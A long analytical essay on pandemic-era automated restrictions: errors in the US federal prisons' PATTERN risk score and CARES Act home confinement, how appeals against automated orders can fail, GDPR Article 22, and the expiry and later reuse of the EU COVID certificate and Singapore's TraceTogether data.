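The January 2021 review found four mistakes in the published scoring. Three items each had the wrong points on one scale. For example, criminal history counted double on the women's violent scale. The fourth mistake was on the scale for any reoffending, where the sheet gave the limit for men's minimum category as 10 instead of 8. The 45-year-old in the example would therefore have counted as minimum in 2020 and lost that status when the Bureau corrected the sheet. The Bureau reassessed 1,745 people in early 2021, ten months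 after releases under the Act began.

The developers' data had deeper faults. Their code had counted people who took part in a course as having completed it, and had treated each day of work in the prison factories as a separate training programme. When the reviewers corrected the data and ran the model again, 37 of the 60 weights changed, and about 11% of men and 10% of women moved to a different category. At the boundary that decided priority, 1,912 people moved from minimum to low risk and 767 moved from low to minimum, so the faults had helped more prisoners than they harmed.

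The largest problem was the calculation of the scores. On 28 November 2020, more than 20% of prisoners, about 26,000 people, had a risk category on file that differed from the one a computer calculated from their records. Staff had saved only the final category, not the points behind it, so reviewers had to pull paper files to look for the cause. Mismatches were most common on complicated items such as misconduct and courses. The Bureau automated the calculation in August 2021, which made scoring more consistent than it had been by hand.

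The cut-offs had also changed without public notice. ProPublica's *Bill Barr Promised to Release Prisoners Threatened by Coronavirus* describes the case of Blayne Davis, a 38-year-old serving time for fraud in a minimum-security camp in Louisiana. His violent score was 7. The chart that the Justice Department published in 2019 put men who scored 21 or less in the minimum category, so he waited for staff to call his name. They eventually showed him a newer chart, from an unpublished draft policy, that set the limit for that category at 6.

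Brandon Garrett, a law professor who studies such tools, told ProPublica that changing the cut points effectively changes the instrument. The change may have been less drastic than it looked, because the Department had also revised the points. The December 2021 review found that the share of prisoners in each category appeared to stay about the same between versions. But Davis could not have known this. A limit that only staff can see does not meet the Siracusa Principles' requirement that rules be clear and accessible.

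### Changing rules for release

The Bureau kept changing the other conditions for release too. On 22 April 2020 it began requiring prisoners to have served half their sentence, or a quarter of it with no more than 18 months left. It also let wardens ask headquarters to approve people who did not meet every condition, but it withdrew that power on 16 November and restored it on 13 April 2021. During the worst winter of the pandemic, wardens therefore could not request approval for a prisoner in the low risk category who had a heart condition. The April 2021 guidance also made people in the low category eligible, according to a study by the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2024).

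The medical requirement was often a bigger obstacle to release than PATTERN, because officials understood Barr's second memorandum to cover only people with a medical risk factor for severe COVID. By June 2020, staff at a Brooklyn jail had found 196 people ineligible, 139 of whom had no such risk factor. The Inspector General argued that keeping healthy, low-risk people locked up left crowded prisons fuller than necessary. The Department replied that places under home supervision were limited and should go to the people most likely to die of COVID.

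By 21 May 2020, about 3,050 people had moved to home confinement, or 1.8% of those in custody, though roughly 20% of the people in custody were in the minimum-risk category under the 2019 rules. In the first year, the Bureau transferred 6,781 people under the CARES Act. Across all legal routes, it sent 28,353 people to home confinement, slightly fewer than the 29,273 of the year before. The number of people in home confinement still rose from 2,649 to 7,514, partly because they stayed much longer.

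### Requests to wardens and judges

Headquarters sent each prison lists of people who might qualify, and prisoners could also ask the warden. At the Coleman complex in Florida, staff reviewed 919 potentially eligible people and denied 623, according to the Inspector General. Hamilton, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union of Louisiana, describes Brandon, a prisoner at Oakdale with no criminal history and a high risk from the virus, who filed a formal request for release. Of about 1,800 people at Oakdale, the prison identified 58 who might be released and found only six of them eligible.

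Few prisoners could check the score behind a refusal. David Patton, the chief federal defender for the New York City area, told ProPublica that clients kept asking about their scores and his office had no answers because the Bureau gave it none. The Inspector General's hotline received more than 800 complaints about home confinement between March and September 2020. The Bureau's public web page on home confinement did not mention the time-served criterion.

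Judges had more power over compassionate release, which shortens the sentence itself. Prisoners could ask the sentencing judge for it 30 days after asking the warden. The Bureau decided who went to home confinement. On 19 May 2020, after a deadly outbreak at the Elkton prison in Ohio, a judge accused officials of "thumbing their noses" at Barr's directive and ordered them to consider people with low risk scores for home confinement, as well as those with minimum scores. An appeals court overturned his order in June.

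Even prisoners approved to go home waited at least two to four weeks, including the 14 days in quarantine that Barr's memorandum required before they left. The quarantine protected families, but an outbreak could spread faster than prisoners could leave. By 13 May, more than 900 prisoners at the Lompoc complex in California had caught the virus, and the prison had sent eight people home under the Act.

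### Reoffending after release

Few of the people sent home were rearrested or returned to prison. According to Bureau figures in *CARES Act Home Confinement*, from the Office of Senator Cory Booker, police had rearrested 22 of the 13,204 people placed at home (0.17%) for a new offence by 27 May 2023. The Bureau's own study reports a failure rate of 4.6% over a slightly shorter period. That rate also counts people the Bureau sent back to prison, which can happen for using drugs or missing a check-in.

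| | Under the CARES Act | Other prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Failed during home confinement, all | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Failed during home confinement, matched pairs | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Reoffended within a year of leaving custody, all | 3.6% | 13.0% |
| Reoffended within a year of leaving custody, matched pairs | 3.7% | 5.0% |

The matched rows compare people with similar ages, records, health and risk categories. In the second row, CARES prisoners failed more often, but they typically spent longer at home and so had more time to fail. After adjusting for time at home, their failure rate was 27% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. In the last row, CARES prisoners did better, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only people who had all been in home confinement. In the home-confinement comparison, the researchers matched only 4,511 of about 12,000 CARES prisoners.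 The safest reading is that longer home confinement did no visible harm to public safety.

The Niskanen Center, a think tank, goes further and takes the low figures as evidence that risk tools can sort prisoners effectively. It compares the 0.17% with a 33.7% rearrest rate over three years among federal prisoners released in 2005, though it warns that the comparison is not one-to-one. PATTERN does sort people by risk. In the December 2021 review, about 11% of men in the minimum category reoffended within three years, compared with 30% in the low category and 74% in the high. But CARES prisoners had also passed checks on their conduct, offence and housing, and many were old or ill, so the score accounts for only part of the low figures.

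It is harder to say whether Barr set the limit in the right place. Researchers could have compared people just above and just below it, who were nearly alike except in their chance of release. The Bureau considered that design for its study but rejected it, partly because it had recorded risk categories and not scores.

### Whether people had to go back

The CARES Act let the Bureau lengthen home confinement "during the covered emergency period" but did not specify what would happen to people at home when that period ended. On 15 January 2021, in the last days of the Trump administration, the Office of Legal Counsel (2021), which gives binding legal advice within the executive branch, concluded that they would have to return to prison unless they qualified under the ordinary limit. Under that reading, someone who went home in 2020 with five years left might have returned to prison in 2023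 for more than a year, then gone home again for the last six months.

The dispute was over whether the emergency period limited when the Bureau could grant a longer stay at home or how long the stay itself could last. The Regulatory Review's *The Justice Department Should Preserve Home Confinement* (2021) argued for the first reading, on the grounds that the Act has no provision for sending anyone back.

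Some people risked years back in prison because they had been sent home early in long sentences. In December 2021, more than 2,800 people at home under the Act had over a year left to serve, and some had more than a decade. On 21 December, after the Bureau had argued that the Act was most reasonably read as not requiring everyone's return, the Office of Legal Counsel (2021) reversed its earlier opinion. PBS NewsHour's *Justice Department says inmates on home confinement can stay out of prison* quotes the Office's conclusion that the law did not require the Bureau to return prisoners "en masse". By then, people had spent eleven months rebuilding their lives under an official opinion that they would have to go back to prison.

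The Department of Justice adopted the second opinion in a final rule on 4 April 2023. The rule let people finish their sentences at home, but the Bureau could still send them back to prison for breaking the rules of home confinement. The programme ended on 11 June 2023, according to Senator Booker's office. In December 2024 President Biden commuted the sentences of nearly 1,500 people who had gone home during the pandemic.

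This sunset clause ended a power to relax a restriction, so under the first opinion people would have had to return to prison when the power expired. Sunset clauses usually protect liberty by ending the restriction itself. Congress could have avoided the dispute by adding a sentence on whether people already at home could stay there.

### PATTERN in 2025 and 2026

PATTERN's emergency use has ended, and it is again used for its original purpose. Prisoners who score minimum or low at two assessments in a row earn 15 days of credit for every 30 days of approved courses and activities, while those in higher categories earn 10. Over a year, that is roughly 180 days compared with 120. The score also affects whether prisoners can use their credits. In *Tinsley v. Carter*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, Ivoree Tinsley challenged the Bureau's refusal, based on his score,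 to apply his credits. In *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia dismissed a petition from a prisoner whose first assessment had put him in the high category.

GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by Congress's audit office, found that the Bureau had completed the first risk assessment within the required 28 days for about 75% of the 57,902 people who entered its prisons between June 2022 and March 2024. The other 14,500 or so waited longer. The Justice Department's duty to report to Congress on the First Step Act expired in 2025, and GAO warned that Congress may now lack information it needs to make decisions about the law.

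## Appeals against automated restrictions

Federal prisoners could ask a warden to send them home, but few could see the score behind a refusal. In Israel, callers to the appeals line often got an answer too late, and users of the NHS app had nobody to call. It helps to consider the parts of an appeal separately, because one missing part can make the rest useless.

### The parts of an appeal

In 2019 the Australian government asked for comments on draft ethical principles for AI, one of which was contestability. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 of the submissions. Most respondents imagined the same steps as for challenging a human decision: the person learns of the decision and how to contest it, gets an explanation, asks for a review and hears the outcome. None described in detail how someone would ask for the review.

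A restriction that lasts only days needs more than this. Seven parts mattered in the pandemic cases:

- notice of the restriction and of how to challenge it
- reasons for it
- access to the data behind it
- a reviewer who can change the result
- an answer while it still matters
- relief while waiting, such as a suspension of the order
- correction of the system, so that the same fault does not catch other people

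Amsterdam's parking fines have most of these safeguards. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how cars with cameras read number plates and software checks whether each driver has paid. A human inspector then checks four photographs for a misread plate or a valid reason for not paying, such as unloading, and in doubtful cases sends a colleague by scooter. The owner has six weeks to appeal on a website that shows the photographs. Amsterdam's motorists therefore had better protection against a parking fine than Moscow's patients had against a fine for missing a selfie request while asleep. Six weeks is reasonable for a fine because the city can refund it, but it is too long for a two-week confinement at home, which cannot be undone.

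The two tables below compare the earlier cases. They leave out Greece's border testing, where a negative result released travellers within about two days.

| Case | Notice | Reasons | Access to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's health codes | The colour changed, often unnoticed until a checkpoint | Usually none, or a general message | None in the reported cases |
| Zhengzhou's red codes | The code turned red | None until inspectors reported | None |
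| Israel's phone tracking | A text message | Contact with a patient | None, as the database was secret |
| Moscow's fines | The fine itself | A missed selfie or other breach | Not reported |
| Poland's app | A police call or visit | A missed or failed check | Not reported |
| NHS app | An alert | Exposure to an unnamed person | None, by design |
| Italy's colours | A published order | A weekly report and scattered rules | Regions could check estimates, residents could not |
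| US federal prisons | Often none unless the prisoner asked | A score above an unpublished limit | Few prisoners saw their scores |

| Case | Reviewer | Speed | While waiting | Correction of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's health codes | Rarely the person who took the call | Hours to weeks | The code stayed | Beijing apologised, but the fault returned |
| Zhengzhou's red codes | The city that had misused the code | Minutes, once staff acted | The code stayed red | The city punished five officials, but red codes returned |
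| Israel's phone tracking | Clerks who could seldom check the facts | Too late for 15% of appeals | Isolation continued | The Supreme Court narrowed the tracking in 2021 |
| Moscow's fines | The city or a court | Few refunds in two months | New fines could follow | The city cancelled 468 night-time fines |
| Poland's app | A police officer, on absence only | The same visit | No automatic penalty | Not reported |
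| NHS app | Nobody | No appeal existed | Users could ignore the alert | Ministers changed the rules in August 2021 |
| Italy's colours | The minister | Seven days for Lombardy | The minister refused a pause | Lombardy corrected its records |
| US federal prisons | The warden, within changing limits | At least 30 days to reach a judge | The prisoner stayed inside | The Bureau corrected the scoring after ten months |

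No appeal suspended a binding restriction in any of these cases. China's new complaints procedure, under Article 74 of the infectious diseases law, also leaves the measure in force until the complaint is decided.

Choosing who reviews an appeal involves a trade-off between speed and independence. Many of the Australian submissions that Lyons and colleagues read favoured review by the body that made the decision, because it can reverse the decision quickly. Others wanted an independent ombudsman, regulator or court, but acknowledged that courts are slow and expensive. Internal review works well for errors such as a wrong phone number, which the ministry can correct, but badly for deliberate misuse, as in Zhengzhou.

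### When the queue outlasts the quarantine

One Australian submission raised the concern that a "flurry of objections" might block decision-making altogether. An emergency makes this likely, since rising infections lead to more orders and therefore more appeals.

Suppose a ministry issues 10,000 quarantine orders a day, each with ten days remaining when the recipient is notified. Four in ten recipients appeal, and each review takes 12 minutes. The ministry has 100 reviewers who each spend six hours a day on cases. These numbers are invented but plausible, since Israel received about 3,200 appeals a day in July and August 2020.

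Each reviewer decides 30 cases a day, so the office decides 3,000 of the 4,000 appeals that arrive and falls behind by 1,000 a day. If it takes the oldest cases first, a person who appeals later in the epidemic waits longer:

| Days since the system began | Appeals waiting | Wait for a new appeal | Quarantine left when the answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 1.7 days | 8.3 days |
| 10 | 10,000 | 3.3 days | 6.7 days |
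| 20 | 20,000 | 6.7 days | 3.3 days |
| 30 | 30,000 | 10 days | None |

In general, if $A$ appeals arrive each day, the office can decide $C$ of them, and each order has $D$ days left, the right becomes empty after

$$t = \frac{D \times C}{A - C}$$

days, here $10 \times 3{,}000 / 1{,}000 = 30$. For a three-day restriction like Chengdu's, the same office would fail after nine days. The ministry could still truthfully report that it was deciding 3,000 appeals a day and releasing many of the people who made them.

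With 150 reviewers from day 30, the office would decide 4,500 cases a day, 500 more than arrive, and would need another 60 days to clear the queue. Starting with 134 reviewers would have prevented the queue from forming. So would a narrower rule that produced 7,500 orders a day, because these would lead to only 3,000 appeals a day. A government that widens a threshold without hiring reviewers therefore weakens the right of appeal, even if it leaves the appeal rules unchanged.

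The order in which reviewers take cases also matters. If they drop expired appeals but still start with the oldest, they review appeals from people who have only a few hours of quarantine left. Starting with the newest would give 3,000 people a day an immediate answer and 1,000 no answer at all. This would spare people many more days of quarantine, but who got an answer would depend on luck.

A more reliable remedy is for an order to lapse if the ministry has not decided the appeal within, say, 48 hours. The ministry would then bear the consequences of having too few reviewers. In this example, it would have to release about 1,000 people a day without a review, and if 5% of them were infected, about 50 infected people would go free each day. Whether that is acceptable depends on who should bear the burden of proof.

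### The burden of proof

An official who hears an appeal may mistakenly release someone who is infected or confine someone who is not. Public health officials have good reasons to act first and hear objections later. Infected people may pass on the virus before they have symptoms, so a hearing before the order would use up the days when isolation does the most good. People who call to appeal also have a motive to claim that they were at home, and if clerks believed every such claim, others would quickly learn to make it.

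These are strong reasons to issue the order at once, but weaker reasons to make the person prove that it was wrong. The state has the location record, the list of patients and the tests, while the person often has no evidence. If she has to prove the error, the side with less information loses whenever the facts are uncertain. Moscow put the burden on the person, although the Siracusa Principles put it on the state.

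How strict the state should be also depends on the system's positive predictive value. Suppose 1,000 people appeal with ten days of restriction left, 5% of them are infected, and each infected person would infect half a person on average if released. Refusing every appeal keeps them at home for a total of 10,000 person-days and prevents 25 infections, or 400 person-days per infection prevented. If only 1 in 16,700 is infected, as in Chengdu, that figure rises to about 334,000. An official could defend a demanding standard of proof at the 5% rate, but hardly at the Chengdu rate.

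Evidence from the person appealing changes the calculation in the same way. If a work rota lowers the estimated chance that a caller is infected from 5% to 1%, keeping people like her at home takes 2,000 person-days of quarantine for each infection prevented. The rota only has to lower the estimated risk enough that the quarantine is no longer justified, not prove that she is uninfected.

A government can therefore confine people on suspicion for a short time, then take on the burden of proof by confirming the record or offering a test. A test also helps the woman who really was on the bus but did not catch the virus. Some people would need a second test, since one taken soon after exposure can miss an infection.

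### Legal rights against automated decisions

The best-known legal protection is Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, or when EU or national law authorises the decision.

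Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions under three exceptions. An emergency restriction would normally rely on the one for decisions authorised by law, which has the vaguest safeguards. For decisions based on contract or consent, the regulation expressly guarantees human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a right to contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, it only requires that law to contain "suitable measures" to protect people's rights, so a parliament writing a quarantine law in a hurry has to decide for itself what appeal would be suitable. Article 22 also restricts the use of health data in such decisions. Without the person's explicit consent, a government would have to show a substantial public interest, because the regulation's permission to use health data for public health work does not extend to these decisions.

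Few of the pandemic cases clearly fell under Article 22 of the GDPR. Russia, China and Israel are outside the EU. Italy's colour-coded restrictions applied to whole regions and needed a minister's signature, and in Poland a failed check went to an officer before any penalty was imposed. Greece's selection of travellers for testing arguably comes closest to being covered.

Since then, the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 22 more broadly. In SCHUFA, a December 2023 case about credit scores, it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, a health ministry could not avoid the Article by having an official sign every order that a program proposed. In another credit case in 2025, the Court held that people have a right to an explanation of how a program used their data.

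The European Commission then proposed to loosen the rule as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that the governments' first compromise text dropped the change to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026), from April, keeps the ban and its limited exemptions, and clarifies when automation counts as necessary for a contract. That clarification would hardly affect quarantine orders, which do not rest on contracts. The governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations over the final text were still to follow, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

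In the United States, the corresponding protection is the constitutional guarantee of due process. *Challenging the Machine* argues that this guarantee requires many government decisions to be contestable, and stresses that the Supreme Court has insisted on notice that people can understand. The unpublished cut-off for federal prisoners is hard to reconcile with that requirement, although prisoners have a narrower right to due process over a transfer home than free people have over a quarantine.

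### Hungary's suspension of data rights

Governments can suspend rights like these in an emergency, when people most need them. On 4 May 2020 the Hungarian government issued a decree that suspended action on data requests connected with COVID-19 until the end of the "state of danger", which had no end date. According to the *Statement on restrictions on data subject rights* (2020) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, the suspension covered Articles 15 to 22 and also applied to requests people had already made. Those articles include the rights to see one's data, to have errors corrected and to object, and the right against automated decisions.

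The GDPR normally gives an organisation one month to reply to a request. Inside Privacy's *Hungarian government suspends GDPR data subjects rights* explains that under Hungary's emergency decree, that month would begin only when the emergency ended, and public bodies could also refuse or suspend freedom of information requests in some situations. HCLU's *Hungarian govt’s decision to limit GDPR rights is disproportionate and unjustified*, a joint letter from civil liberties groups, objected that the decree also restricted complaints to the regulator and access to the courts. A Hungarian quarantined because of a wrong address could have asked for a correction and legally received no answer until long after the quarantine ended.

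The EDPB did not rule out restrictions on data rights in a pandemic, but it argued that they must be limited in scope and time and that a pandemic alone does not justify every restriction. In its view, a suspension with no clear end would amount to a blanket denial, because a request must be handled in time "to be meaningful and effective". The state of danger ended in June 2020, so the suspension lasted about six weeks, three times as long as a 14-day quarantine.

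### Designing a right to contest

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, observe that American proposals for regulating AI mostly concern whole systems, through measures such as audits and impact assessments. They argue for adding an individual right to contest decisions, based on due process. They sort such rights along two lines: whether the law sets fixed rules or flexible standards, and whether it concerns procedure or also the grounds on which a person should win. Applied to quarantine, the four types might look like this:

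| | Fixed rule | Flexible standard |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The ministry must answer within 24 hours | The ministry must answer promptly |
| Substance | A negative test on day five ends the order | An order must end when it is no longer proportionate |

The pandemic cases support using fixed rules rather than flexible standards. A court usually has to decide what a standard such as "promptly" or "proportionate" means, and most quarantines end before it can. Fixed rules are cruder, and a government might have to revise one, such as the test on day five, when a new variant arrives. But a clerk can apply a fixed rule in a minute and the person restricted can check the result, which also shortens the queue of appeals.

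Public reactions to government AI suggest that an effective way to challenge decisions may also matter for trust. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, ran a survey experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and the risk assessment of people seeking bail. For each topic, they read one of five versions, chosen at random. One version described human officials, and another described AI and its benefits. The other three also described AI and its benefits, but each added a different warning: that the government might become dependent on the AI, that its decisions were hard to contest, or that nobody could see how it worked.

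People then rated how far they felt that control over important decisions was slipping away, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Version | Average sense of lost control |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits only | about 4.5 |
| AI, with decisions hard to contest | 5.36 |
| AI, with dependency | 5.43 |
| AI, with opaque decisions | 5.43 |

Trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 when people read only about the benefits, even though their sense of control fell. When they read any of the warnings, trust dropped below its level for human officials, and 66% to 71% wanted the state to use less AI.

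The experiment cannot show how much of this was due to contestability. The three warnings had almost the same effect, so people may have been reacting to bad news about AI in general. No version described human officials whose decisions were hard to contest, so we cannot tell whether people reacted to the machine or to the missing appeal. The scenarios were also hypothetical and concerned ordinary administration. Someone frightened of a new virus might tolerate having less control, and someone wrongly confined might resent it more.

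### Who found which errors

Individual appeals mostly found errors in individual records. A person knows that she was at home, or that a tourist could not have been inside a quarantine hotel, but she cannot know that a threshold is too wide, that a formula mishandles blank fields or that other people's scores are wrong. Lyons and colleagues report the same concern in the Australian submissions, some of which noted that bias is hard to see from a single case. One, from a forum run by the accounting firm KPMG, said that "the onus of contest shouldn't rest solely with victims".

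Auditors and official reviewers found the statistical errors. Israel's State Comptroller calculated how few of the tracked contacts were infected and found data that the Shin Bet failed to delete. Reviewers for the US Justice Department found the scoring errors in PATTERN and the 26,000 mismatched risk categories, which no prisoner could have discovered from his own file. In Italy, Lombardy and the national health institute traced the false reading to incomplete records, but only after the region objected that the reading did not fit its case numbers. These reviewers could see all the records at once, but they usually came too late to help anyone already confined.

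Courts dealt mainly with legality. Israel's Supreme Court required the government to obtain a statute and later to justify each renewal, but it did not release individual people from quarantine. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, court remedies generally address a decision's effect on particular people rather than on groups. They therefore suit someone with an incorrect record better than shopkeepers in a region closed by mistake, who could not bring a class action.

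Journalists were best at finding secret rules and deliberate abuse. ProPublica reported the unpublished limit for federal prisoners, and press coverage preceded both the investigation in Zhengzhou and the best-known cancellation of fines in Moscow. Reporters need sources willing to speak and a story that interests readers, so they found the bedridden professor sooner than thousands of people with similar but less striking cases.

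Some scholars and submissions propose collective appeals. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. Some of the Australian submissions supported class actions, or letting advocates act for people who lack the means. In a pandemic, a group could seek a change to the rule itself, which an individual usually cannot do on appeal. A group challenge would probably be too slow to shorten anyone's current quarantine, so it could only supplement a fast individual appeal.

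*Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) notes that challenges can also help a government discover systemic errors. For this to happen, the office handling them has to compare appeals instead of closing them one at a time. In Israel, a wrong phone number produced 44 mistaken orders, and reviewing them separately at 12 minutes each would have taken nearly nine hours. A clerk who noticed that callers were all disputing the same patient's movements could have cancelled all 44 together, including those of people who had never called.

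## Expiry dates and later uses of the data

A successful appeal ends only one person's restriction. The legal power behind the restriction, the system that applies it and the records that system has gathered can all outlast the emergency, and ending one of them does not end the others.

| Case | Legal power | System | Stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital COVID Certificate | Expired on 30 June 2023, after one extension | The World Health Organization took over the technology | Checkers kept nothing, but national health records remained |
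| Singapore's TraceTogether | A minister set its end at 5 January 2024 | The government dismantled it | The government deleted all but the data from one murder case |
| Israel's phone tracking | Expired in July 2021 and returned briefly that winter | The Shin Bet kept its database | Due for deletion after 14 days, with some lapses |
| China's health codes | No set date; most controls ended from December 2022 | Scanning stopped, but some functions moved to new codes | Some places deleted it and others kept it |
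| NHS app | None, as its alerts were only advice | Closed in April 2023 | Phones deleted contact codes after 14 days |

The EU certificate had an end date from the start, and checks left almost no records. Singapore made a promise about its data, found that the promise was wrong, and then passed a law that let a minister decide the end date.

### The EU Digital COVID Certificate

By early 2021 several EU countries were exempting vaccinated travellers from tests or quarantine, each with its own paperwork. The European Commission proposed a common certificate in March, and it came into use on 1 July. *Regulation (EU) 2021/953* (2021) entitled people to a free certificate, on paper or on a phone, if they had proof of vaccination, a negative test or recovery from COVID-19. A recovery certificate was valid for at most 180 days.

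Each certificate carried a barcode containing the holder's name, the medical fact being certified and a digital signature. The issuing authority used a secret key to calculate the signature from the other contents. The checker's phone held a matching public key, which could be used to confirm the signature but not to create one. If a forger changed the date of a vaccination, the signature would no longer match. After confirming the signature, the phone could apply a fixed rule, such as a limit on how long ago the holder was vaccinated, and the checker compared the name with the one on an identity document.

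All of this worked offline, so the issuing authority did not learn where the holder had shown the certificate. The regulation did not provide for an EU database of holders. The EU's gateway for connecting national systems passed on the issuers' public keys. Under the regulation, destination countries and transport companies were not supposed to keep personal data from the certificates. Scanning a Chinese health code at a door, by contrast, often recorded the visit.

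The certificate was meant to lift restrictions. Under the regulation, it should not encourage new ones, and nobody should need a vaccination certificate to travel. At first, though, travellers could still face rules based on where they had come from, much like Greece's grey list. In January 2022 EU governments agreed to base travel rules on each person's own status instead, according to the European Commission's *EU Digital COVID Certificate*.

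National law governed uses of the certificate within a country, and Italy required it for much more than travel. From 15 October 2021, public and private employees needed one to enter their workplaces. Those without one lost their pay but kept their jobs, and those who entered without one risked a fine of €600 to €1,500. A rapid test was valid for 48 hours and cost about €15, so an unvaccinated person working five days a week needed three, costing about €45 a week. From mid-February to late March 2022, workers over 50 could not use a test and needed proof of vaccination or recovery.

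Italy's workplace rule was due to expire on 31 December 2021. The government extended it twice, and it ended on 30 April 2022.

The EU regulation was also supposed to last only twelve months. The Brussels Times' *EU officially extends Covid Digital Certificate for another year* reports that the EU approved the extension two days before the deadline. The renewal widened the scheme slightly by letting countries issue certificates to participants in clinical trials and recognise more types of test. By August 2022 no EU country restricted travel within the Union. Legislators could have repealed the regulation then, but they left it in force for about ten more months. Keeping it beyond June 2023 would have required another law, and they let it expire.

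The regulation's expiry ended the countries' EU duty to issue and accept the certificates, and the EU legal basis for processing people's data for that purpose. It did not affect national vaccination records, which the regulation had never governed. Italy's workplace rule rested on Italian decrees, so the expiry would not have ended that rule if it had still been in force.

The technology also remained in use after the regulation expired. The next day, 1 July 2023, the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted it for a global network to verify health documents. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a global digital health certificate* reports that the Commission would keep the EU gateway running until the end of 2023 and that EU governments encouraged one another to keep issuing identical certificates. Countries join the WHO's network voluntarily, and the WHO has no access to personal data. The network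 may later carry other documents, such as the international vaccination certificate that some countries require for yellow fever.

This is mission creep because a tool for one disease may now serve others, but it is mild because nobody's records moved to a new user. The main effect is on the next emergency, when a government could demand proof of vaccination or a test much sooner than in 2021, when the EU took three and a half months to go from a proposal to a working certificate. That would help if the alternative were closed borders, but it would also make a workplace rule like Italy's easier to introduce before anyone had shown that it was needed.

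### TraceTogether's broken promise

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 as a phone app and later added a small token for people without a suitable phone. The devices used Bluetooth to record which other users had been close by. A second system, SafeEntry, recorded people's visits to buildings. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the government's digital programme, explained in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021) that TraceTogether did not collect location data, and that its encrypted records stayed on the device and were deleted after 25 days. Infected users uploaded their records by entering a code from the health ministry.

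The app's privacy statement promised that the ministry would use the data solely for contact tracing, and Balakrishnan repeated this in June 2020. In late October a member of the public asked him whether he was sure the promise ruled out using the data in murder cases. According to Mothership (2021), a Singapore news site, his staff then told him that the Criminal Procedure Code applied. Section 20 of the Code lets the police order anyone to produce data for an investigation, and the police had already asked for TraceTogether data once.

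Balakrishnan began an internal review, but the promise stayed on the website for another two months. On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could use the data, and Tan (2021) confirmed in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that they could. The privacy statement changed that afternoon, according to *TraceTogether and police investigations*, a speech by the opposition member Giam (2021).

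Balakrishnan admitted the next day that he "had not thought of" the Code. This is plausible, and nothing suggests that he meant to deceive users. But a privacy statement cannot override a criminal statute, so the promise was unreliable from the first day. *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, an analysis from the American think tank CSIS, notes that the police could also use data from BluePass, a tracing device for migrant workers.

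### Singapore's law on serious offences

On 8 January the government acknowledged its error and promised legislation, as MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), a statement on the digital ministry's website, records. Parliament debated the bill on 2 February under an urgent procedure. The Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) limited public agencies to contact tracing, with an exception for investigating seven categories of serious offence:

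- unlawful use or possession of firearms, explosives or other dangerous weapons
- terrorism
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing a life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody, where the person is likely to harm others
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- serious sexual assault, such as rape

These limits overrode other laws and covered data that the systems had already collected. Nobody had to obey a police order for the data in an investigation of a lesser offence. An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The minister could add tracing systems to the law by order, but only Parliament could add to the offences for which police could use the data.

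Ministers argued that no one would refuse to let the police read the token of a kidnapped child. Tan, the junior home affairs minister, gave the example of finding a terrorist's accomplices before a second attack. Giam, who reluctantly supported the bill, asked whether solving a crime was worth it if people switched off the app and an outbreak went undetected.

Both sides had a point, but the police gained little from their access to the data. Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, told Parliament that the police had requested the data only once, over a murder in May 2020, and had got nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app. Criminals who plan ahead can also avoid being recorded by leaving the token at home.

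The harm to contact tracing is harder to measure. In the month after the disclosure, 350 people asked the government to delete their data and 390,000 joined the programme. But Giam pointed out that users could pause the app or not use it, and deletion requests do not count those people. Even a small drop in use matters, because the system records a meeting only if both people have a working device. If uptake fell from 80% to 75%, the system would miss about one in eight of the meetings it would otherwise have recorded.

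### Singapore's shutdown and deletion

The law required data collection to stop after a date chosen by the minister. The agency running each system then had to delete its records as soon as practicable. Giam called this a sunset clause but objected that it gave no criteria and that COVID might never disappear. The systems would continue until the minister chose an end date, so this is not a sunset clause in the usual sense. The same bill did set an expiry date, 8 April 2022, for a different part of the Act, which allowed the government to restrict movement and gatherings.

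The minister used the power almost three years later. On 9 February 2023 the government told people that they could uninstall the app and return their tokens. According to MDDI's *Further Step Down of TraceTogether Programme* (2023), it kept the app available and planned to refurbish the tokens in case a new variant appeared. Mothership (2023) reports that the health ministry had by then deleted its identifiable data, but the government still held users' registration details. MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) gives the end date as 5 January 2024. By 1 February the government had deleted the remaining data, and it dismantled the servers.

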